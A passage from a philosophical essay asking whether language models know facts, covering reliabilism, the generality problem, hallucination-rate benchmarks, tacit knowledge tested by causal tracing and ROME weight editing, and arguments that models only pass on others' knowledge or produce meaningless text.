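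The analogy with Sally therefore supports less than it seems to. Her case shows that someone can still know a fact after losing the evidence for it, but a model may never have had the evidence. A reliabilist can accept that such a model knows the fact, since the theory requires only a reliable way of acquiring and keeping it. But that conclusion then rests on the theory, and Sally's case adds little support.

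### Chicken sexers

Reliabilists would like a real example of someone who knows something without ever having had reasons for believing it. Philosophers often mention chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females for the egg industry. According to the usual story, they do this quickly and almost perfectly, and have no idea how. In one embellished version, they think they are using sight but are really using smell.

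In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar reported that expert chick sexers could sort about a thousand chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy. How they do it is mostly not a mystery. A very experienced sexer showed Biederman and Shiffrar where to look in photographs of the chicks' cloacal region, the area around the opening under the tail. A small structure there tends to bulge outwards in males and to be flat or hollow in females.

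They then showed 18 photographs, including rare and difficult ones, to people with no experience, who were right about 60 percent of the time, a little better than chance. After reading a short instruction about which structure to look at and what shape to look for, the same people judged the photographs again in a different order and got 84 percent right, at least as well as a group of experts did.

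Photographs are easier to study than a wriggling chick, and a minute of reading wouldn't make anyone a professional. Some sexers may also be unable to describe what they do in hard cases. But chick sexing has a visible basis that an expert could point to. Japanese researchers had described the anatomy by the 1930s, and schools taught it. There is no good evidence that sexers rely on smell.

Philosophers can still use the legend as a thought experiment, but it then settles nothing that the case of Norman the clairvoyant didn't. It is also a weaker example than Norman, because the sexer in the legend would have a reason to trust his judgments. His employer keeps telling him that he is nearly always right. He can't explain how he tells a male from a female, but he can say that he has sorted thousands of chicks with few mistakes. An internalist could accept that as a justification.

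### Knowledge as a set of abilities

Some philosophers prefer to start from what models can do rather than from theories of human belief. The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul propose that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which consists of certain abilities. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have, and ask how much worldly knowledge instrumental knowledge might contain.

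Their proposal has several parts that someone could accept separately. They claim that the ability to produce appropriate words across many tasks is enough for knowledge of a kind. They explain this ability by saying that models infer the structure of a task, such as what a question about a capital requires. They also suggest that this structure might reflect some of the causes and objects in the world behind the text, in which case the model would have recovered some worldly knowledge. How much would depend on whether a model of the world is useful enough for its tasks to be worth building.

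Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the proposal in *LLMs don't know anything*. They find language models impressive, and possibly interesting for cognitive science, but object that Yildirim and Paul treat them as agents when they are only models. They also object to inferring causal understanding from appropriate outputs. The objection about agency is serious if abilities have to belong to someone. A map can be useful for getting to Paris, but people don't credit it with the ability to find its way there. However, a map doesn't answer questions, and it isn't clear why having abilities should require being an agent in any rich sense.

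The more immediate difficulty for an ability account is reliability. Even a good archer sometimes misses, so an ability needn't be perfect, but it is unclear how often a model can get capitals wrong and still have the ability to name them. A model that is good at capitals could also guess that the capital of Burundi is Gitega and be right, without the answer coming from its general ability. Sosa's account rules out such cases by requiring that the particular success be due to the ability. A bare list of abilities doesn't include that requirement, so instrumental knowledge seems to fit the claim that a model "knows geography" better than the claim that it knows this one fact.

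### Which process produced the answer?

Saying how reliable a model is turns out to be harder than counting its correct answers. When a model answers "Paris", one series of events takes place inside the computer, but it can be described in many ways:

- predicting the next token
- answering a factual question
- recalling the capital of a country
- recalling the capital of a large and well-documented country
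- answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France

All of these descriptions are accurate, but they differ in how often they lead to the truth. Next-token prediction produces novels, jokes and lies as well as facts, so it isn't a reliable source of truths. Recall of well-documented capitals is probably close to perfect. The last description covers only one answer, so its reliability is 100 percent just because that answer is correct. If reliabilists can't say which description counts, we can't use their theory to decide whether the model knows the answer.

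This is the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who argued it most forcefully in a 1998 paper, said that a solution must choose the description on principle, not to fit a verdict one already wanted. It must also give sensible verdicts and keep to the spirit of reliabilism.

An experiment with birth dates shows how much can depend on the choice. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked seven models, two of them in two versions, for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages. The people came from lists of French, Japanese and Ethiopian people and of people from Portland, Oregon. They worded the question about each person in 32 slightly different ways, such as asking for the "day" instead of the "date".

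They scored consistency as the chance that two of the 32 answers, picked at random, would agree. The score is the sum of the squares of each date's share of the answers, so a model that gives one date 24 times and another 8 times scores 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63 percent.

The best model, the July 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, gave the correct date 54.4 percent of the time. But when all 32 of its answers for a person agreed, it was right 90.8 percent of the time. The models' answers were also more consistent for more famous people, with fame measured by views of the person's Wikipedia page (the correlation across all models was 0.72).

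Suppose GPT-4 gave the right birthday for a famous French actress, and would have done so however the question was worded. We could correctly describe the answer as coming from a process that is right about half the time or from one that is right nine times out of ten. Consistency isn't a safe general guide to accuracy. Falcon-7B, a weaker model, was perfectly consistent about 20 people but had the right date for only one of them.

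Jacomy and Borra conclude that models can know some things, when luck can be ruled out, but do not know where their knowledge ends. That may be about right for models from 2023, but some recent ones are much better at declining to answer, as the figures below show.

James Beebe proposed a principled answer to the generality problem in 2004. He starts with all the cases in which a system solves the same kind of problem by the same method, and keeps dividing them as long as the division changes the success rate. Fame and consistency make a large difference to GPT-4's success with birthdays, so they belong in the description of the process. Whether the question begins with a capital letter presumably matters much less. The idea is attractive and easy to apply to a model, since researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times.

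There may be no good place to stop dividing. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson argued in 2013 that some further division will always change the success rate, until every group contains only correct answers or only wrong ones. A belief then counts as reliable exactly when it is true, so even a lucky guess counts as perfectly reliable.

In 2006, Juan Comesaña suggested another solution, which is to describe the process as forming *this* belief on the basis of *this* evidence. He argued that everyone needs some account of what a belief is based on, so reliabilists may use one too. This might work for Sally, at least on the morning when she read the newspaper. It helps with a model that answers from its weights only if the model's training text counts as its evidence, which was the doubtful part of comparing the model with Sally.

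In practice, people pick a description that suits their purpose. Someone preparing a geography quiz cares how good the model is at capitals, not birthdays. That is sensible, but it makes the answer to "Does the model know?" depend partly on who is asking.

### Two models with the same number of right answers

A testing firm called Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer factual questions correctly and how often they give wrong answers when they could have admitted ignorance. Its test covers law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as:

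incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The bottom of this fraction leaves out the correct answers. So the rate isn't the share of a model's answers that are wrong, though it is easy to read it that way. It is closer to how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. (Even that is loose. A wrong answer may be a falsehood that the model picked up in training, and some guesses turn out to be right and count as correct.)

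The rates differ widely. Artificial Analysis gives 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

This affects reliability. If two models each get 60 out of 100 questions right and guess at these two rates on the other 40, then, ignoring partial answers, the first gives 0.59 × 40 = 23.6 wrong answers and the second gives 0.04 × 40 = 1.6. The first is therefore right on 60 ÷ 83.6, or about 72 percent, of the questions it answers, and the second on 60 ÷ 61.6, or about 97 percent.

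Sixty is an invented figure, and it makes the gap a bit too wide. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the number of correct answers, while Argon's real score was about 48 percent. Where Artificial Analysis gives enough numbers, the real shares can be worked out in the same way:

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
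| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 96% |

Fable gets far more questions right than Argon, though an answer from Argon is more likely to be true. If knowledge is a matter of getting things right, Fable knows more. But a person who can't check an answer has more reason to trust one from Argon.

A low guessing rate doesn't by itself make a model's answers trustworthy. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8 percent. If a model with that rate got only 5 questions out of 100 right (another invented figure), it would give wrong answers to about 8 of the other 95, so most of its answers would be false.

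The generality problem arises here too. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort, so "Carbon answering a question" isn't a specific enough description of the process. Argon's rate also changed with the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put it at 15 percent in September, when the model got 50 percent of the questions right, so about 87 percent of its answers were true. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, and Argon's rate on the new set was 4 percent. The new questions may not fully explain the drop, since the rate for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, only went from 51 percent to 50.

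GPT-6 Astra raises a stranger problem for this view. At its release, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate was 51 percent, down from its predecessor's 92 percent, while its share of correct answers had risen only modestly. If a model knows a fact only when its answers are generally reliable, the new model may know many facts that the old one didn't, even though both answered those questions correctly. It would have gained this knowledge mostly by declining to answer other questions. But whether a model knows the capital of France shouldn't depend on whether it guesses at the capital of a medieval duchy.

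Sosa's hunter describes the change better. The old model could answer many of the same questions correctly, but it tried to answer nearly all of them. Its correct answers may have been apt, and so animal knowledge, but it chose very badly which questions to answer. The guessing rate mostly measures that choice. It can also mislead in the other direction, since a model that behaved like Albert would decline to name the year of Elizabeth's death, and the test would give it no credit for a date it could have recalled.

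Reliabilists don't usually say how reliable a method must be to produce knowledge, though 72 percent seems too low and 97 percent perhaps high enough. But even very high reliability isn't always enough for knowledge. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of ten million can be almost certain that it will lose, yet most people would say that she doesn't *know* it will until the draw. Similarly, a model that answers "No" whenever anyone asks whether some obscure chemist won a Nobel Prize will be right well over 99 percent of the time without knowing anything about any of the chemists.

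## The view that knowledge is a causal structure inside the model

On the third view, a model knows a fact only if something inside it corresponds to that fact and produces the right answers. The model that answers "No" about every obscure chemist differs from one that has learned something about each chemist more in what causes its answers than in how often they are right.

The philosopher Martin Davies developed the idea in 1990, with the much smaller neural networks of that time in mind, and Budding applies it to language models. Davies looked for something between *explicit* knowledge and mere *conformity* to a rule. An expert system such as Cyc has explicit knowledge, because a stored statement produces its answer. A system conforms to a rule if the rule correctly describes what it does.

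A system can easily conform to a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and those with floppy ears are dogs, and equally well to a rule about slit and round pupils. Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would show which rule better describes its behaviour, but not what happens inside it. Davies's notion of *tacit knowledge* falls between conforming to a rule and having the rule written out in the system. The rule is not written out, but a structure inside the system corresponds to it and causes the behaviour.

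### Fitting a rule and following it

Philosophers had already argued about whether there is any such middle ground. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two groups of Danish schoolboys learning English, one from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin and the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow the same sentences, so the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what every boy says, but each *guides* only the boys who learned from it. For Quine, a rule guides someone only if they can state it and it is a cause of what they do. Both grammars also fit what native English speakers say, but neither guides them.

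Noam Chomsky and his followers thought native speakers unconsciously follow one particular set of rules. Quine asked what could make this true of one set and false of another that allows the same sentences. Asking the speakers wouldn't help, because the linguist doesn't yet know what the question means. Quine was willing to consider other evidence, such as which inferences speakers accept, but he thought Chomsky needed to explain it. Most people think Chomsky answered him, but King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he didn't.

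The same challenge applies to a language model. The rule "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" fits its answers, but so would a long list of separate habits, one for each way of asking. Davies replies to Quine that these arrangements differ in what causes the answers, and an experimenter can find out which one a system has by interfering with it.

### Three constraints on tacit knowledge

Budding explains Davies's conditions with a toy network that can output only "Paris" or "Berlin". Its inputs are prompts such as "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", and it always gives the right city. To have tacit knowledge of where these landmarks are, it must meet three constraints:

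1. *Semantic description*: its inputs and outputs must stand for something. This lets us group the prompts by meaning, with all those about the Eiffel Tower's location in one group and all those about the Brandenburg Gate's in another.
2. *Causal systematicity*: the processing must match those groups. A single mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, must lie behind all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another behind all the answers about the Brandenburg Gate.
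3. *Syntactic structure*: the inputs in a group must share some physical property that sends them to the right mechanism. (This has nothing to do with grammar.) For instance, one pattern of activity might occur whenever a prompt is about the Eiffel Tower.

This view depends mainly on causal systematicity, which means that a network's answers to different prompts about the same fact share a cause. A network that had memorised each prompt with its answer would behave identically on those prompts. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can alter whatever produces "Paris" for one prompt about the Eiffel Tower, so that the network answers "Berlin". If the prompts share a cause, the network's answers to the other prompts about the tower will change too, but its answers about the Brandenburg Gate will not. If the network has memorised separate pairs, only the one answer will change.

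The second half of the test matters as much as the first because the whole network causes everything it outputs. A mechanism counts as the cause of answers about one fact only if changing it leaves answers about other facts unchanged.

### Why Davies thought neural networks would fail

Davies denied that neural networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they couldn't meet the third constraint. In a symbolic program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. A neural network represents coffee by a pattern of activity across many units, and this pattern may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the patterns differ, there is no guarantee that the same mechanism will process both.

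Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. A language model starts from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. This similarity may be enough for the network to process inputs that mean nearly the same thing in the same way.

But a model could still process inputs differently even if they start close together. Budding accepts that researchers struggle to confirm directly that the processing is the same, and relies on experiments that change a model's internals. The main one comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022).

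### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, being located in, and Seattle. To find out which hidden states matter for recalling the fact, they used a method called *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times:

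1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell properly what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The model computes the rest as usual.

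If restoring a single state brings "Seattle" back, that state was carrying information the answer depended on. Two differences between probabilities of the correct answer measure this:

- total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
- indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports one trace of a similar prompt in which the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one, a total effect of 0.922. The effect was smaller for most facts, and Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts.

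Restoring a single layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points on average. At that token, the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention contributions only 1.6. When the researchers restored a state in one of the lowest layers but froze the later MLPs at their corrupted values, the recovery disappeared. This suggests that the MLPs retrieved the fact.

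Meng and colleagues propose that the MLPs in the middle layers look up what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. When the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", it has not yet reached "is in downtown", so it must look up several properties of the tower before the sentence specifies which one is needed.

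The pattern was similar in other models with up to 20 billion weights. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the tracing in a two-layer toy model and again found the larger effect in the earlier MLP.

In one exception, the model's answer about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric depended on "Mitsubishi" and not on "Electric", which is reasonable. In another, its answer about where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the word "Madame". That looks more like a guess from a French title than a memory of the woman, though a test that only checks answers couldn't distinguish the two.

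A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's hidden states, can show that a fact is present without showing that the model uses it. Tracing tests whether the model uses the fact by changing the hidden states and measuring the effect on the answer. But hidden states exist only while the model is processing a text, so tracing doesn't establish where the weights store the fact.

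### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

To test their account of storage, Meng and colleagues tried to overwrite facts by changing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one matrix in an MLP, W, as a kind of address book. Multiplying W by a list of numbers that stands for a subject (the key, k) gives a list that stands for what the model has learned about that subject (the value, v). To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME works in three steps:

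1. *Find the key.* Run the model on several short texts ending in "Eiffel Tower", read off the numbers that enter W at the last token, and average them. Call the result k′.
2. *Find a new value.* Search for a list v′ that would make the model say the tower is in Rome if the layer produced it. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the Eiffel Tower remains a tower.
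3. *Change the matrix.* Replace W with a new matrix W′ that turns k′ into v′ and otherwise disturbs the address book as little as possible.

The formula for the last step is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) ÷ ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

The matrix C summarises the keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text and helps the edit avoid changing other entries. Multiplying W′ by k′ gives Wk′ + (v′ − Wk′), which equals the intended v′. The edit is called "rank one" because the added part is a single column multiplied by a single row. The whole edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

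In examples on the project's web page, a model edited in this way treats the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome when asked how to get there from Berlin, and suggests places in Rome when asked what is nearby. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that the edit changed the model's knowledge and not only its output. They name two marks of knowing a fact: the knowledge should carry over to new wordings and contexts, and changing it should leave other facts unchanged.

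They measured both on thousands of invented falsehoods. The table gives some results for GPT-2 XL. *Fine-tuning* here means further ordinary training on the new statement that changes only one layer. The constrained version also limits how far each weight can move.

| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred in other wordings | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
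| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

"Preferred" means only that the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Ordinary fine-tuning often also changed the model's answers about similar subjects, while the constrained version often failed when the wording changed. ROME mostly avoided both problems. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as inventing the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, an error it had also made before the edit.

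A single change altered the answers to many prompts about the same fact and left most answers about other facts unchanged. Budding points out that we would expect this of a causally systematic network. The scores are not perfect, perhaps because some units help to represent several unrelated things. Budding therefore treats the evidence as preliminary, but thinks at least some language models probably have tacit knowledge.

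### An edit can work where the fact isn't stored

If facts are stored in the layers that tracing identifies, editing should work best in those layers. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already got right. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible.

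In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. ROME worked well in layer 6 even for facts that tracing located in much earlier or later layers.

Edits scored above 96 percent on average in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is nearly the same task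 as tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think that tracing shows where information about a fact is present during processing, which is a different question from where best to intervene.

This weakens the inference from editing to tacit knowledge. A successful edit shows that one change *can* control many answers about the Eiffel Tower, but not that a single structure controlled them beforehand. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) also shows that the rank-one form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer someone edited. Because the inserted fact leaves a recognisable mark, it would be risky to assume that ordinary training stores facts in the same form.

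On Davies's account, the common cause could be spread over several layers, as Budding suggests. Hase's results would then count against the method of finding it rather than against its existence. But someone who wants to credit a model with tacit knowledge of a particular fact still has to find the cause that the model's original answers share.

### What the edits leave unchanged

Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

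*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, follows this up with informal tests, mostly on GPT-2. After the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model produced text consistent with the tower being in Rome if the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". A prompt about Rome without those words produced text about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still led to the Eiffel Tower, so the city the model linked to the tower depended on the wording of the prompt.

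Edits also sometimes failed to carry over when a prompt referred to the same thing in different words. After an edit that changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model output "English" when the prompt named her and "French" when it identified her by one of her films. An edit that made cheese come from cow dung did not change the model's output about the French word *fromage*, though it did change its output about some individual cheeses.

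The way a transformer reads its input probably explains part of this. GPT-2 starts with a fixed list of numbers for each token, adds another for the token's position, and brings in context only in later layers. The name "Eiffel Tower" therefore starts out much the same in every prompt that uses it. This answers Davies better than general closeness of meaning does. But a description such as "the iron tower built for the 1889 World's Fair" has little in common with the name at the start. If the model processes the two in the same way, its later layers must have connected them.

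Causal systematicity is always relative to some pattern in the inputs, and the edits suggest that a model can be systematic about one pattern but not a wider one. ROME found a single point of control for questions that *name* the tower and ask where it is, but not for all the behaviour that depends on the tower being in Paris. The strict version of this view requires one internal state to underlie all the behaviour that depends on a fact, so these results give little support to the claim that GPT-2 knows where the Eiffel Tower is.

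The strict version may be too demanding. People who are learning a language can often translate a word into their own language but not the other way, and we would still say they know something about what the word means. Editing a model also isn't much like telling a person something. The LessWrong post compares it to brain surgery, and a surgeon who could change one memory would probably leave a person with contradictory beliefs too. The person could notice the contradictions and work out what to believe, whereas the tested models just continued the prompt.

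These tests used only a handful of examples, and the models are now very old. How edits affect related facts was still an open question in 2026. NAISS (2026), Sweden's academic supercomputing body, lists a Chalmers University project that began studying this question in March. The project again uses the Eiffel Tower as an example, with an edit that places it in Berlin.

In another recent criticism, *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that those who explain a model by looking inside it often mistake their own concepts for the model's. They contrast a chatbot with a simple score that a clinic might use to decide which patients with chest pain a heart specialist should see the same day. The score adds one point for an abnormal heart trace and another for a raised blood marker, so these categories are part of how it works. "The location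 of the Eiffel Tower" may not, in the same sense, be part of how GPT-2 works.

Interventions can partly test whether the researcher's category matches something in the model. It would match if editing "the location of the Eiffel Tower" changed every answer that depends on that location and no others. The cases of *fromage* and the actress suggest that the match is only partial.

### Is the structure knowledge, or only its cause?

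Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. Knowing what the capital of France is seems to require some idea of what a capital is, but a model could have a structure that links "France" to "Paris" without that idea. People can speak grammatically without having the concepts they would need to state the grammar. They can also use a belief for many purposes, but they use a tacitly known rule of grammar mainly to produce and understand sentences.

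A more basic problem is that Davies's constraints don't seem to require truth. The model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome appears to meet them about as well as it did before the edit, but it doesn't know that the tower is in Rome, because the tower isn't there. The constraints therefore describe something closer to belief than to knowledge. Adding a requirement of truth doesn't quite solve the problem. Suppose someone edits a model as a joke so that it places a certain painting in Rome, and a year later the owner happens to sell the painting to a museum there. The model's answers now share a common cause and are true, but only by luck.

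So the structure can't replace the reliabilist's requirement of a reliable process, but the two work better together. A common cause inside the model gives us something like a belief, and the way training produced that cause can make the belief true by more than luck. The structure may also help with the generality problem, since answers that share a mechanism could count as results of the same process. That would be less arbitrary than choosing a description of the process to suit a geography quiz, though the researcher would still have to choose which pattern in the inputs to look for.

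Davies doesn't require a system to have any access to the structure. English speakers put words in the right order without being able to state the rule they follow, and on his account they can still tacitly know it. Quine did require that someone guided by a rule be able to state it. A language model can meet that requirement easily, but doing so doesn't settle what guides its output. A current model could probably summarise both grammars in the Danish schools, but this wouldn't show that either guides its sentences. It can also state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but that statement is one of the outputs we are trying to explain.

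Even access to the structure wouldn't satisfy an internalist. If a model correctly reported that its answer came from the MLPs in layers 4 to 9, it would have described the computation behind the answer without giving any evidence that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

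## The view that models only pass on what others know

A printed atlas contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but nobody thinks the atlas knows it. The geographers who made the atlas know it, and so do the readers who learn it there. On the fourth view, a language model also passes on facts without knowing them, and a researcher who finds the mechanism that produces the answer "Paris" has only learned how the model passes on that fact.

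Some defenders of this view compare models to libraries, while others argue that a model's words mean nothing, that it is indifferent to truth, or that its apparent knowledge doesn't guide what it does. These arguments aren't all compatible. The library comparison, for instance, is meant to explain why a model's words do have meaning.

### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like libraries and the printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view *bibliotechnism* and ask how something without beliefs could produce meaningful text. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name refers to the poet. The name on a photocopy of that page also refers to him, even if a faulty copier made the copy by accident, because a causal chain links it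 to what the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's meaning *basic* and the copy's *derivative*.

A photocopier repeats old sentences, but models produce new ones. To show that new sentences can also have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald compare some simpler machines:

- One machine copies single words at random from human texts. If it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word has a meaning but the sentence has none, because the combination is an accident.
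- Another takes a human sentence and swaps the names. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the machine reliably keeps the structure of the original.
- A language model reliably keeps something looser, which they call intelligibility. If developers trained it on gibberish, it would presumably produce gibberish.

This explains why "Paris is the capital of France" is meaningful when a model outputs it, but not why it is true, since "Lyon is the capital of France" is just as meaningful. A bibliotechnist has to add that models also learn which claims people usually make, and that people are usually right about capitals.

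Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have just defended. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

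Perhaps "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre because of some person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who gave feedback in training, the developers, the user and the reader. They think the reader is the most promising, but a reader can also make sense of letters that the wind carved in sand by chance. A simpler explanation is that the model itself intends the name to stand for Robespierre. *Interpretationists* in the philosophy of mind hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald claim that anyone who takes this theory seriously should become more confident that models have beliefs, but they don't claim that the theory is right.

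A bibliotechnist might answer that the new name is shorthand for the description around it, whose words all have inherited meanings.

This is a fair reply for Robespierre, whom many authors had described. In Lederman and Mahowald's other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. The reply is less convincing there because nobody had described that picture.

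### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's words have even derivative meaning. Their argument is short:

1. Words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

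To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita said something false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. She can have this intention without being conscious of it, as long as she has a concept for each kind of bat and one of them explains what she said.

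The second premise rests partly on a claim about how models process text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the cricket bat, so nothing inside the model could determine which is meant. But the encoding is the same only at the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that later layers bring in the surrounding text, so the hidden state for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This leaves open whether such states amount to concepts.

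Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English\*, with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English\* would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier would also make the same copies from English\* pages, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. Their better objection is that a model changes its source material too much to preserve the original meaning, like someone who copies a book carelessly.

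Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions a bat, she will take the word to mean the animal, much as if a competent speaker had written it. They call this *ersatz meaning*. On their account, she can gain knowledge this way, but not from testimony, because the model has asserted nothing. Their view fits badly with the idea that models pass on what others know, since it makes learning from a chatbot more like learning from smoke that there is a fire than like hearing a witness repeat what she heard.

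Even if a model's words were meaningless, it might still know things. The woman who lost her speech after a stroke knows that it is raining without producing any words. So the argument counts against models having knowledge only if they also lack the internal states she has.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. They reasoned that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to say what is true, or intends to sound like a normal speaker. In either case, they concluded, it is indifferent to truth even when it gets things right.

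A bullshitter can still know a great deal. An advertiser who would say anything to sell cigarettes may know exactly how dangerous they are. Indifference to truth describes a speaker's motives, so it doesn't show that the speaker lacks knowledge. To show that a model lacks knowledge, one would have to show that nothing inside it tracks the truth.

The argument also infers what a model does from what its developers trained it to do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a similar inference the *redescription fallacy*. Someone commits it by concluding that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that developers trained it to predict them. This inference leaves out later training, which may reward factual accuracy, and any abilities the model acquired because they helped with prediction.

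Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, is more moderate. She counts a model as bullshitting if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and argues that models can do this but, with suitable guardrails, need not. The guessing rates that Artificial Analysis measured fit her view better than the blanket charge that models bullshit. A model that nearly always declines when it can't answer correctly may not care about the truth, but its answers are clearly sensitive to something connected with the truth.

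### Stating a rule and following it

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, grants that chatbots have knowledge, but only in roughly the way books contain it. He doubts that they have beliefs, because he thinks believing something involves committing to it despite uncertainty. His main argument is that what a chatbot states doesn't guide what it does.

Broersen's best example is chess. Chatbots could recite the rules perfectly, including obscure ones that many amateurs don't know, and then make an illegal move in the middle of a game. He argues that they learned to recite the rules from texts about the rules and learned to play from records of games. Their recitation and their play usually agree because the people who wrote the texts also played by the rules, not because anything in the model connects the two.

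Broersen supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a model on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but report games played correctly. The model would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, without any sign of a conflict. He concludes that this disconnect is a permanent feature of systems trained to predict tokens, and that more training only hides it.

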